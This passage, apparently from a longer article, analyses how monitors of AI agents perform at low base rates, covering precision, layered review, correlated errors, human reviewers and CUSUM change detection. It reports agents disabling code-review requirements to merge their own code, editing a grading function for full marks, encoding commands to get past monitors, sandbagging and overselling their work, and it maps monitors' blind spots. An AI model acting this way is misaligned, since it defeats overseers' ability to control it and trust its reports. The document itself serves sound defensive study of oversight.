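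The false alarm rate also depends on the unit being counted. Axelsson grouped the records into events of ten, and pointed out that different detectors and intrusions may need different units. For agents, the unit is usually the tool call or the session. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless calls after its second pass. If a session contained 50 such calls and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the session would be 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or about 18%. Errors probably cluster in certain sessions, which would make the true figure lower. Still, a monitor can have a low rate per call and a high rate per session, so operators can compare two monitors only if both rates use the same unit.

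### Why AUROC hides the problem

AUROC compares random harmful sessions with random harmless ones, so it stays the same however rare harm is. It also weights all false-positive rates equally, although an operator can use only a tiny part of that range.

Two monitors can have the same AUROC but differ in how many harmful sessions a reviewer finds. In a hypothetical example for the company with 100,000 sessions a day, monitor A scores 8 of the 10 harmful sessions above every harmless one and scores the other 2 at random. Its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Monitor B scores every harmful session above exactly 90% of the harmless ones, which also gives an AUROC of 0.90. A reviewer who reads the 100 highest-scoring sessions each day finds at least 8 harmful ones with monitor A but none with monitor B, which ranks 9,999 harmless sessions above the first harmful one.

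Even with an AUROC much closer to 1, a reviewer may still have to check many harmless sessions before reaching a harmful one. Ignoring ties, an average of (1 − AUROC) × 99,990 harmless sessions rank above a harmful one, which is about 1,000 at an AUROC of 0.99 and 100 at 0.999.

The ROC curve, which plots recall against false-positive rate and whose area is the AUROC, has the same drawback. If the false-positive axis runs from 0 to 100% and is 10 centimetres wide, a rate of 0.008% lies less than a hundredth of a millimetre from zero. Axelsson ended the axis of one graph at 0.01% to make the relevant part visible.

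F1 depends on the base rate of the test set because precision does. TraceAegis reports F1 scores on test sets in which 19% of runs were abnormal, and TrajAD reports them on data in which half were. These scores don't show what fraction of alarms would be correct if 0.01% of sessions were harmful.

Reporting recall at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.01%, is more informative, but it takes a lot of harmless data. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n harmless sessions, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.008%, a tester would therefore need about 37,500 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

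Recall at a fixed review budget is closer to what an operator needs. If the company can review 100 sessions a day, recall is the share of that day's harmful sessions that are among the 100 with the highest scores. The budget determines the threshold, so the operator doesn't have to know the base rate. With 10 harmful sessions a day, precision can't exceed 10% at this budget, but the reviewers can finish the work. The disadvantage is that they would still read only 100 sessions on a day with 500 harmful ones.

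### How often real agents misbehave

The base rate in the worked example is an assumption, but the research lab Transluce has measured two kinds of misbehaviour in real traffic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. It measured monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, and overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is.

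A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one example, a project required a reviewer's approval and a passing automated check before anyone could merge code into its main branch. The agent switched off both requirements, merged its own unreviewed code and switched them back on. The merge triggered an automatic deployment.

| Collection | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
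|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 sessions | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |
| Transluce's own sessions | 0.0% of 3,671 sessions | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |

Part of the difference may come from who used the agents and how. An agent can evade a check only if there is one, and many coding sessions have none. According to *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, one user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit rules for code review. Without those cases, the SWE-chat rate would be about 1%. So an operator can't assume that a base rate measured on someone else's traffic applies to their own.

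These rates also come from a monitor that makes mistakes. Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against a written rubric, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every severe verdict, a step added to reduce false positives. Without such a check, a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless transcripts would produce about half of a 1.9% rate. The monitor probably missed some harm too, because lies by omission were hard to find and a transcript often doesn't show how much damage a skipped test did.

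Some kinds of agent misbehaviour are not rare, and the base-rate argument is weaker for these. At a base rate of 2%, the monitor in the worked example has a precision of 62%, which is workable. In Vaid's teams, where up to 94% of agents cheated, almost any alarm about cheating would have been right.

But a monitor's overall precision can be much higher than its precision for a rare, serious harm. Suppose 2,000 of the company's 100,000 daily sessions involve misbehaviour, including 10 with data theft. A monitor that looks for misbehaviour in general, with the same recall for every kind, raises 2,580 alarms a day. Of these, 62% are correct, but only 8 alarms, or 0.3%, concern data theft. Axelsson similarly noted that intrusion detection is a choice among many kinds of intrusion, not a single yes-or-no question. An operator should therefore calculate precision separately for each kind of harm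 that calls for its own response.

Uncertainty about the base rate is a reason to calculate precision for several base rates, as in the first table, rather than leave the base rate out. A low base rate is hard to estimate precisely. Even if the 0.0% for monitor evasion in Transluce's data means that there were no cases in 3,671 sessions, the 95% upper limit is about 0.08%. For the company with 100,000 sessions a day, that allows anything from no harmful sessions to 80 a day. If a developer publishes recall and false-positive rate for the same unit, operators can apply the ratio R/F to their own estimates of the base rate.

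### Agent monitors at realistic base rates

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published *MALT* (2025), a set of transcripts for testing monitors. It contains agents' attempts at METR's test tasks, which human reviewers labelled for behaviour such as reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a good score) and sandbagging (hiding one's real abilities).

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests with two of the original monitors and three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, with particular attention to false positives. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every model caught, OpenAI's o3 found that it shared a software library with the program grading it, and edited the scoring function to always give itself full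 marks. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to judge the logs.

A 5% false-positive rate is reasonable for research but very high for routine monitoring. In the worked deployment, it would produce 5,000 false alarms a day, so even a monitor that caught all 10 harmful sessions would have a precision of 0.2%. The same monitor would have a precision of 29% at a base rate of 2%, which is similar to the SWE-chat figures. Hall and Thompson similarly conclude that the models they tested don't seem feasible where an operator must catch nearly every case.

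Recall in real use could also be lower than on this test. METR warns that MALT has few natural examples of concerning behaviour, and that the prompted ones are often obvious. Most of the sandbagging cases come from models that researchers told to sabotage a task, and the researchers then edited those instructions out of the reasoning. METR therefore considers strong results on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

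Alarms are much more likely to be correct in an investigation after a known incident. Hall and Thompson describe METR's inquiry into a group of OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. These transcripts came from agents involved in the hack, so the base rate was far higher than in ordinary traffic. METR worried instead that its AI analysts were unreliable. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

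*PreAct-Bench* (2026) accounts for the base rate in its scoring. Its 1,000 synthetic trajectories have 5 to 10 steps each and come in pairs, one ethical and one unethical, for the same task. The monitor receives only the steps before the first openly unethical act and must predict whether one will follow. For example, a university agent may publish admission criteria and revise their weights to favour applicants already chosen in secret, though each step is legitimate on its own.

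The benchmark converts each monitor's results to the precision it would have if 8% of cases were harmful. The 8% is the estimated share of real users' requests to AI models that are malicious, which the paper acknowledges is only a proxy for how often the models themselves misbehave. The benchmark classes a monitor as informative if its precision at this base rate is at least 70% and it misses no more than 25% of unethical trajectories. None of the models in the main comparison met both conditions.

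| Model | Missed | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 27% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 32% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 45% | 83% |

An 8% base rate is still 800 times the 0.01% rate in the worked deployment. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's result implies a false-positive rate of about 0.8%, so its precision would fall from 89% to about 0.9% in that deployment. GPT-5.4's perfect precision means it raised no false alarms in the test. But even if all 1,000 trajectories had been harmless, a test of that size could not rule out a false-positive rate of 0.3%. At that rate, GPT-5.4 would raise 300 false alarms a day in the deployment, and its precision would be about 2%.

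Which of the two versions of Qwen3-8B ranks higher depends on the measure. On the balanced benchmark, the version that reasons before answering has the lower F1, 0.63 against 0.73, and *PreAct-Bench* treats this as a loss of performance. But reasoning cut the implied false-positive rate from about 7.4% to 1.0%, while recall fell only from 68% to 55%. At a base rate of 0.01%, the reasoning version would have about six times the precision of the other. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B showed no similar gain from reasoning. On the benchmark, its reasoning version missed 52% of unethical trajectories and had a precision of 88%.

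### When a false alarm is worth its cost

A missed catastrophe costs far more than a false alarm, so a precision of 0.8% may be perfectly acceptable. Decision theory makes this objection exact. Let c_F be the cost of a false alarm, c_M the loss that an alarm prevents when a session is harmful, and p the probability that a session is harmful given its score. Raising an alarm is worthwhile when p × c_M is greater than (1 − p) × c_F, which means when

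p > c_F / (c_F + c_M)

If a false alarm costs $20 of a reviewer's time and catching a harmful session saves $20,000, the cutoff is about 0.1%. A session deserves an alarm even if the chance that it is harmless is 99.8%. To apply the rule to a raw score, the operator can rewrite it with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a score occurs among harmful sessions than among harmless ones. The alarm is worthwhile when

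likelihood ratio > (1 − π) / π × c_F / c_M

In the worked deployment, the required strength of evidence is 9,999 × 20 / 20,000, or about 10. Rarer harm requires stronger evidence, unless the cost of missing it rises in proportion.

At these prices, the monitor's 1,000 daily false alarms cost $20,000 and its 8 catches save $160,000. It would pay for itself as long as a catch saves more than 125 times what a false alarm costs. The objection is therefore partly correct, since low precision alone doesn't make a monitor useless.

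Lowering the threshold further can cost more than it saves. Suppose a lower threshold would raise recall from 80% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 10%. The company would catch another 1.5 harmful sessions a day, worth $30,000, but pay $180,000 for another 9,000 false alarms. The decision depends on the precision of the additional alarms, which is much lower than the average precision.

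The formula stops being helpful when a miss would be catastrophic. If a miss costs a billion dollars, the cutoff is 0.000002%, and applying the rule in the worked deployment would mean reviewing practically every session. The monitor would then be useful only for setting the order of review. That order still matters when reviewers can read only 100 sessions a day, and the operator can account for cost by ranking sessions by p × c_M instead of p. A session with a 0.1% chance of a $10 million loss then comes before one with a 50% chance of a $1,000 loss.

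The formula also gives every false alarm the same weight and assumes that a reviewer recognises a true one. Axelsson doubted the second assumption, believing that a security officer would quickly learn to ignore all alarms if precision was low, even with time to investigate each one. A reviewer who did the same would miss all 8 true alarms.

The right cutoff depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Stopping a session interrupts someone's work, so c_F is high and the cutoff should be too. Both are lower for a brief slowdown like the one in Somayaji's kernel extension. Acting on every signal is wasteful because most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as a way to avoid both extremes.

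### Measuring how common harm is

A monitor that is too noisy to catch individual cases may still be able to count them. Hall and Thompson consider AI auditors extremely useful for this purpose, because an estimate of average misbehaviour doesn't require every case to be found. If q is the share of all sessions that the monitor flags, then q = πR + (1 − π)F, and solving for the base rate gives

π = (q − F) / (R − F)

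This works well if harm is fairly common. At a base rate of 2%, the monitor in the worked example flags 2.58% of sessions. If the operator puts the false-positive rate at 0.9% or 1.1% when it is actually 1%, the estimated base rate is 2.1% or 1.9%, which is close enough for most purposes.

At a base rate of 0.01%, the same small error ruins the estimate. The monitor flags 1.008% of sessions, and almost all of these are false alarms. An operator who believes the false-positive rate is 0.9% will estimate a base rate of 0.14%, about 14 times too high, and one who believes it is 1.1% will get a negative estimate.

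Reviewing a random sample of the alarms avoids this dependence on F. In the worked deployment, a team would expect to find about 10 harmful sessions by reading 1,260 alarms, but would have to read about 100,000 unselected sessions to find as many. To estimate the total number of harmful sessions, the team could multiply the share of sampled alarms that were correct by the total number of alarms, then divide by recall. With only 10 cases, the 95% interval would run from about half the estimate to nearly twice it. The estimate also depends on recall measured on test cases. If those are easier to spot than real cases, as METR suspects of many in MALT, recall will be overstated and the estimate will be too low.

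## Layers of review and the people who read the alarms

An operator can raise precision by having a second, more expensive monitor check the first one's alarms before a person reads them. In the worked deployment, where 10 of 100,000 daily sessions are harmful, a monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% raises 8 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Suppose the second monitor has the same rates and the two monitors' errors are independent. It passes on 80% of the correct alarms, about 6, and 1% of the false ones, about 10, which raises precision from 0.8% to 39%.

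This lowers combined recall to 64%, because each monitor misses a fifth of the harmful sessions it reads, and the second reads only the sessions that the first flagged. The first layer should therefore have a low threshold, even if that causes many false alarms. The table shows three layers with independent errors and invented prices. The first has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and the other two have the rates given above.

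| Reader | Sessions read per day | Harmful sessions passed on | Harmless sessions passed on | Cost per session | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 100,000 | 9.5 | 9,999 | $0.001 | $100 |
| Layer 2 | 10,009 | 7.6 | 100 | $0.10 | $1,001 |
| Layer 3 | 108 | 6.1 | 1 | $5 | $538 |
| Person | 7 | | | $20 | $142 |

The whole arrangement costs under $1,800 a day, while running the third monitor on every session would cost $500,000. About six of the seven alarms that reach a person are correct.

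### When monitors make the same mistakes

These results depend on the errors being independent. If the second monitor in the two-layer example passes on half of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, about 500 remain each day and precision drops to 1.3%.

The second monitor could do this and still have a false-positive rate of 1% over all harmless sessions. Let F be the false-positive rate of both monitors and ρ the correlation between their false alarms, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both monitors flag exactly the same harmless sessions. The share of the first monitor's false alarms that the second passes on is

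F + ρ(1 − F)

With F at 1% and the same 6.4 correct alarms a day, even a weak correlation does a lot of damage:

| Correlation | Share of false alarms passed on | False alarms left per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 39% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 60 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 109 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 505 | 1.3% |

Testing each monitor separately would give the same result in all four cases. To find out whether a second layer works, a tester has to run it on the first layer's false alarms.

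Monitors often share weaknesses that can lead to the same mistakes. If a security engineer asks an agent to break into a test server, the commands look like an attack to any monitor that reads only the transcript. Adding a second monitor with a better model may not help, because the engineer's permission is in a document that neither monitor has access to. Two monitors may also make the same mistakes because they use the same vague policy or the same underlying model.

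Still, a second layer can be useful even with the same input. In Anthropic's first tests of auto mode, the second pass let through only about one in 21 of the first pass's false alarms, but it also dropped about 11% of the correct ones. The first pass was deliberately overcautious, which left many easy mistakes for the second to correct.

Correlated misses help when both monitors must flag a session to raise an alarm. If the second monitor misses only sessions that the first has already missed, the pair catches 80% of harmful sessions, compared with 64% if their misses were independent. Correlated misses are a problem when an operator runs two monitors side by side and raises an alarm if either flags a session. Two independent monitors would then catch 96%, with almost twice as many false alarms as one monitor, but two that miss the same sessions would still catch only 80%.

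The shared blind spot that most worries AI safety researchers is a monitor that sides with the agent. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents used inside the companies. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitoring, such as that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment and that the monitors themselves can be trusted.

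METR acknowledged a similar weakness in its investigation of the Hugging Face hack. According to Hall and Thompson, METR's analysis might not hold if its AI analysts were deceptive. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company. Using a monitor from a different developer is a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee independent errors, because models from different companies may learn from similar data and will read the same misleading transcript.

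### OpenAI's monitoring systems

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff used. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each session in full, including the agent's private reasoning, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor found agents encoding commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not found any sabotage or scheming.

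Across tens of millions of sessions, the system raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Even if every alert was false, the false-positive rate at that severity was at most about 0.01%. This is close to the 0.008% at which half the alarms in the worked deployment would be correct, so a strong model can raise few enough false alarms to be usable where harm is rare.

A monitor that raises few alerts may also be missing a lot, and OpenAI had no confident estimate of how much its monitor missed. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, but this probably overstates its recall, because employees are more likely to notice obvious misbehaviour, which is probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch.

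Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from custom or local setups, was outside the system. Across tens of millions of sessions, that could still be thousands. A monitor cannot catch harm in a session it never reads, and an unusual setup may carry more risk than an ordinary one. This is why monika_j and Hobbhahn put coverage first among the claims an evaluator should check.

By October, OpenAI had a system with several layers, which it set out in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026):

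- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations.
- Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation.
- People then respond to the cases that remain.

Probes suit the bottom layer because the agent's model computes its activations anyway, so reading them takes little extra computation. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it efficiently in real time. Probes may also make different mistakes from a model that reads text, because they use different evidence. An investigating agent could add more evidence if it can look outside the transcript, for instance to check whether somebody approved a command. Both are reasons to expect the layers' errors to be less correlated,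 but only a test on the earlier layers' errors would show how much less.

OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming. Recorded incidents are realistic, but somebody had to notice each one, so recall on them may be higher than on harm in general. Simulated attacks can include behaviour nobody has yet seen in real use, but only if the testers think of it. Audits of current traffic are the most direct way to look for misses that neither the monitors nor the testers anticipated.

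### Sampling the sessions that nobody flagged

OpenAI's October system also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to the later layers for checking. Without this sample, those layers would check only activity the first layer had flagged, so the operator would learn about the first layer's false alarms but not its misses.

In the worked deployment, the first monitor leaves about 99,000 sessions unflagged each day, and 2 of them are harmful. A 5% sample contains about 4,950 sessions a day and, on average, one harmful session every ten days, or about 3 a month. Each harmful session in the sample represents 20 in the unflagged traffic, so the operator would estimate 60 misses a month, which is the true number.

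Because there are so few cases, the estimate's 95% interval is wide, from about 12 to 175 misses. The monitor catches 240 harmful sessions in the same month, so its recall could be anywhere from 58% to 95%.

A large enough sample is informative even if it contains no harmful sessions. By the rule of three used earlier for false-positive rates, a clean 5% sample puts a 95% upper limit of about 60 on the number of misses. After one clean day with 8 catches, recall could still be as low as 12%, but after a clean month with 240 catches, the lower limit rises to 80%. The operator learns much faster when misbehaviour is common. If 2% of sessions were harmful, the monitor would miss 400 a day, and the daily sample would contain about 20 of them.

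This assumes that whoever checks the sample recognises every harmful session. A second monitor with a recall of 80% would find an average of 2.4 of the 3 harmful sessions in a month and raise almost 1,500 false alarms. If it missed the same kinds of sessions as the first monitor, it might find none, and the operator would wrongly conclude that recall was high. At least part of the sample should therefore go to a checker that works differently, such as a person or a model with access to more evidence.

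An operator can also get more from the same effort by sampling unevenly. Sessions that score just below the threshold are more likely to be harmful than the rest, so the operator might check half of them and 1% of the others. To keep the estimate unbiased, each harmful session found in the first group counts as 2 and each one found in the second counts as 100. The operator should still sample some low-scoring sessions, because a session that builds a backdoor from ordinary steps would be among them.

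### How people miss rare targets

The human reviewer at the end of the chain makes mistakes too, and psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In the best-known experiment, published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search simulated baggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

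Many experiments have since reproduced this "low-prevalence effect". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rare can raise miss rates from 10% to 30–40%, and that radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as novices.

Psychologists explain much of the effect with two thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and may also stop sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to attention drifting away from the task.

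Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such decisions, separates a person's ability to tell targets from other items from the person's readiness to report one. If H is the share of targets reported, F the share of other items wrongly reported, and z the function that converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

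Sensitivity, d′, measures how well someone can tell targets from other items, and the criterion, c, measures how reluctant they are to report a target. Someone who catches 90% of targets and wrongly reports 10% of other items has a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of 0. If the same person becomes more reluctant and catches only 65% of targets while d′ stays the same, false alarms fall to about 1.5% and c rises to about 0.9. Caruso and colleagues describe changes in the criterion, not in sensitivity, as the main cause of the effect.

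This shift is partly justified, since the decision rule in the previous section also requires stronger evidence when harm is rarer. The problem is that people adjust to the rarity even in tasks such as cancer screening, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

If reviewers of agent alarms behave in the same way, adding an earlier layer can help them catch more harmful sessions by making correct alarms more common. For example, a reviewer might miss 35% of harmful sessions when they are rare among the alarms and 10% when they make up about half. In the worked deployment, that reviewer would catch 5.2 of the 8 harmful sessions among the first monitor's 1,008 alarms. A second, independent monitor in between would pass on only 6.4 of those 8 sessions, among about 16 alarms, but the reviewer would catch 5.8 of them.

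The miss rates in that calculation come from searches of images. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram stays in view until the radiologist moves on, unlike the brief signals in older vigilance studies. A saved transcript also stays in view, while watching an agent live is closer to the vigilance task. But a transcript reviewer also has to follow an argument and apply a policy, which is more like classifying a case than spotting an object.

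In classification tasks, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without being told whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include milder cases. With feedback, they became too strict instead, as in visual search. Reviewers of agent sessions might therefore miss real harm or start to treat trivial faults as harmful, depending partly on whether they get feedback on their earlier decisions.

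Attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one improved detection, which was to insert bursts of trials where targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This remedy also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a version that would be easier to use at work. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, with one present in 10% of the real trials. Scattering 50 extra trials with a known target and feedback among 250 real ones worked about as well as a single burst. The students found more of the real targets, took longer to answer that there was none, and raised no more false alarms.

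Many countries already require airports to use a similar system, which projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards, mainly for training and to check performance. An operator could plant known harmful sessions among the alarms in the same way, which would also measure how many the reviewers catch. At the experiment's ratio of one planted case to five real ones, a team with 1,008 alarms a day would read about 200 extra transcripts.

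The planted sessions would have to resemble real harm. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted trials. Reviewers trained on planted token thefts might therefore get no better at noticing a backdoor. Even where planted cases help, they may not be the best use of effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

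### How many alarms a person can handle

Industrial plants have long set limits on alarms per operator. Under the ISA-18.2 standard, about 150 alarms a day at one operator's position, roughly one every ten minutes, is likely to be acceptable, and about 300 is the most an operator can manage. The first monitor raises 1,008 alarms a day, more than three times that maximum. Using two independent layers reduces this to 16, far below the maximum.

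These limits are only a loose guide for agent monitoring, because reading a transcript usually takes longer than responding to a pressure warning. If each review takes 20 minutes, 16 alarms take a little over five hours to review, and 1,008 alarms take 336 hours, which is a full eight-hour shift for 42 people. An operator should set the limit from measured review times and leave room for days with many alarms.

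The kind of false alarm matters as well as the number. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. The practitioners confirmed that their tools raised many false alarms, but attributed most of them to "benign triggers", activity that the tool had detected correctly but that had a legitimate explanation within the organisation. The security engineer's authorised break-in is an example. A second monitor with the same transcript would probably flag it again, whereas checking it against a list of approved tests could clear the alarm before it reached a person.

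Sometimes the user who gave the agent its task reads the alarm, as with the monitor OpenAI built to pause long-running agents. The user often knows things a central reviewer doesn't, such as whether a strange command was intended, but also has a reason to dismiss the alarm, because the work has stopped. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative, then tuned it to interrupt less often.

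In Anthropic's August test of auto mode, paid testers refused only 14% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, which gives some idea of how much users catch unaided. They were judging commands during ordinary work, without a monitor's warning, so users who learn why a session has stopped may do considerably better.

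## How fast a change can be detected at a given rate of false alarms

A fixed threshold tests each score separately. Ten sessions in a row that score just below it raise no alarm, although together they may be strong evidence that an agent's behaviour has changed. A monitor can use that evidence by adding up scores across sessions, but this takes time, and any harm continues until the alarm. Statisticians have studied the trade-off between false alarms and delay since the first control charts, and in simple cases they know the shortest delay that any method can achieve at a given rate of false alarms.

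### Control charts and cumulative sums

Walter Shewhart's control chart compares each new measurement with fixed limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the normal mean. Suppose an operator plots a monitor's average score every hour and watches only the upper limit. If the hourly averages follow a normal distribution, about 1 in 741 exceeds the limit when nothing has changed. The average run length, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm, is then 741, or about a month of hourly averages.

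The chart catches large jumps quickly. If the mean rises by four standard deviations, the next value has an 84% chance of exceeding the limit. If the mean rises by only one standard deviation, each value has a 2.3% chance, and the alarm takes 44 hours on average. The chart is slow to detect small, persistent changes because even twenty high values in a row don't trigger an alarm if each is within the limit.

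In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. Let zₜ be the score at hour t, in standard deviations above the normal mean. Starting from S₀ = 0, the operator calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold h. The 0.5 is half the rise that the operator wants to catch. Subtracting it makes the sum tend to fall in normal operation and climb after the change. The sum can't go below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up a deficit that would hide a later change.

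In this invented series, the mean rises by one standard deviation after hour 4, and the threshold is 4.8.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score zₜ | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Sum Sₜ | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

CUSUM raises the alarm at hour 11, seven observations after the change began. No score comes near 3, so Shewhart's chart raises no alarm. At this threshold, CUSUM runs for about 770 hours on average before a false alarm, slightly longer than the chart. It detects a rise of one standard deviation in about 10 hours on average, compared with 44 for the chart. The chart detects a jump of four standard deviations faster, usually after one observation, compared with two for CUSUM. An operator who worries about both small and large changes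 can run both methods.

### The shortest possible delay

The general form of CUSUM works for any kind of observation. If normal observations follow a distribution p and observations after the change follow a distribution q, the rule is

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ln[q(xₜ) / p(xₜ)])

The fraction is a likelihood ratio comparing behaviour after the change with normal behaviour. If the hourly scores follow a normal distribution and the change raises their mean by one standard deviation, the logarithm of this ratio is zₜ − 0.5, which gives the rule for those scores.

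Comparing methods requires a measure of delay that doesn't depend on when the change occurs. In 1971, Gary Lorden defined the worst-case delay as the largest average number of observations from the change to the alarm, across every possible time of the change and every possible series of observations before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that begins when the sum is at zero, because the sum is then furthest from the alarm threshold.

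Lorden proved that, as the required average run length grows, no method can have a worst-case delay proportionally shorter than CUSUM's. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion. Both results assume independent observations and known distributions p and q. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) places Moustakides's result among the foundations of the field.

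The delay depends on how different p and q are, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln[q(x) / p(x)]

This is the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation after the change. It is zero if the distributions are identical and increases as they become easier to tell apart.

After the change, CUSUM's sum rises by D per observation on average, so it reaches h in about h/D observations. Before the change, the sum tends to fall, and each return to zero begins a new attempt to reach h. An attempt succeeds with a probability of at most e⁻ʰ, so a false alarm takes at least eʰ observations on average. An operator who wants an average run length of γ can therefore set h to ln γ, and the delay is

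delay ≈ ln γ / D(q‖p)

The approximation is most accurate when false alarms are very rare. For the hourly scores, where D is 0.5, it gives a delay of 13 hours, while the real average is about 10. One reason is that eʰ gives an average run length of 122 hours in that example instead of 770.

Suppose now that a cheap monitor flags 1% of an agent's steps during normal work and 5% after its behaviour changes. Each flagged step adds ln(5%/1%), or 1.609, to the sum. Each unflagged step subtracts 0.041, because unflagged steps are slightly more common in normal work. The divergence is

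D = 0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.0412 = 0.0413

An average run length of 10,000 steps then gives a delay of 9.21 / 0.0413, or about 223 steps. In that time, the changed agent produces about 11 flagged steps, compared with about 2 for a normal one. The table gives the delay for other changes, using a CUSUM designed for each.

| Share of steps flagged after the change | Delay at an average run length of 10,000 steps | Delay at 1,000,000 steps |
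|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,353 | 3,530 |
| 5% | 223 | 335 |
| 10% | 64 | 96 |
| 50% | 6 | 9 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer increases the detection delay by only half, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length. The size of the change affects the delay much more. An operator who wants faster alarms therefore gains more by using a monitor that better separates normal from changed behaviour than by accepting more false alarms.

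A CUSUM designed for the wrong change can be slow to detect the actual one. If the operator expects the share of flagged steps to rise to 5% but it rises only to 2%, the sum still falls by 0.008 per step on average after the change, so it may take an extremely long time to reach the threshold. The sum tends to climb only if more than about 2.5% of steps are flagged. To cover a range of changes, the operator can run several CUSUMs, each designed for a different one. Running ten multiplies the false alarms by at most ten. Raising every threshold by ln 10 compensates for that, but detecting the rise to 5% then takes about 56 more steps.

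### Betting against normal behaviour

A newer branch of statistics describes the same evidence as a bettor's wealth. The bettor starts with $1 and bets at every step that the agent's behaviour is not normal. In the example, a flagged step multiplies the wealth by 5 and an unflagged step by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the behaviour is normal, the bets are fair, since 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.95/0.99 = 1, and the bettor cannot expect to gain, however they decide when to stop.

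Statisticians call such a wealth an e-process. It is never negative, and its expected value under normal behaviour is at most 1 at any stopping time, even if the decision to stop depends on the data so far. This implies Ville's inequality: the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α under normal behaviour is at most α. For example, if a bettor had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, a plan to stop there would have an expected value above $1, which is impossible. The same inequality is why a CUSUM attempt succeeds with a probability of at most e⁻ʰ.

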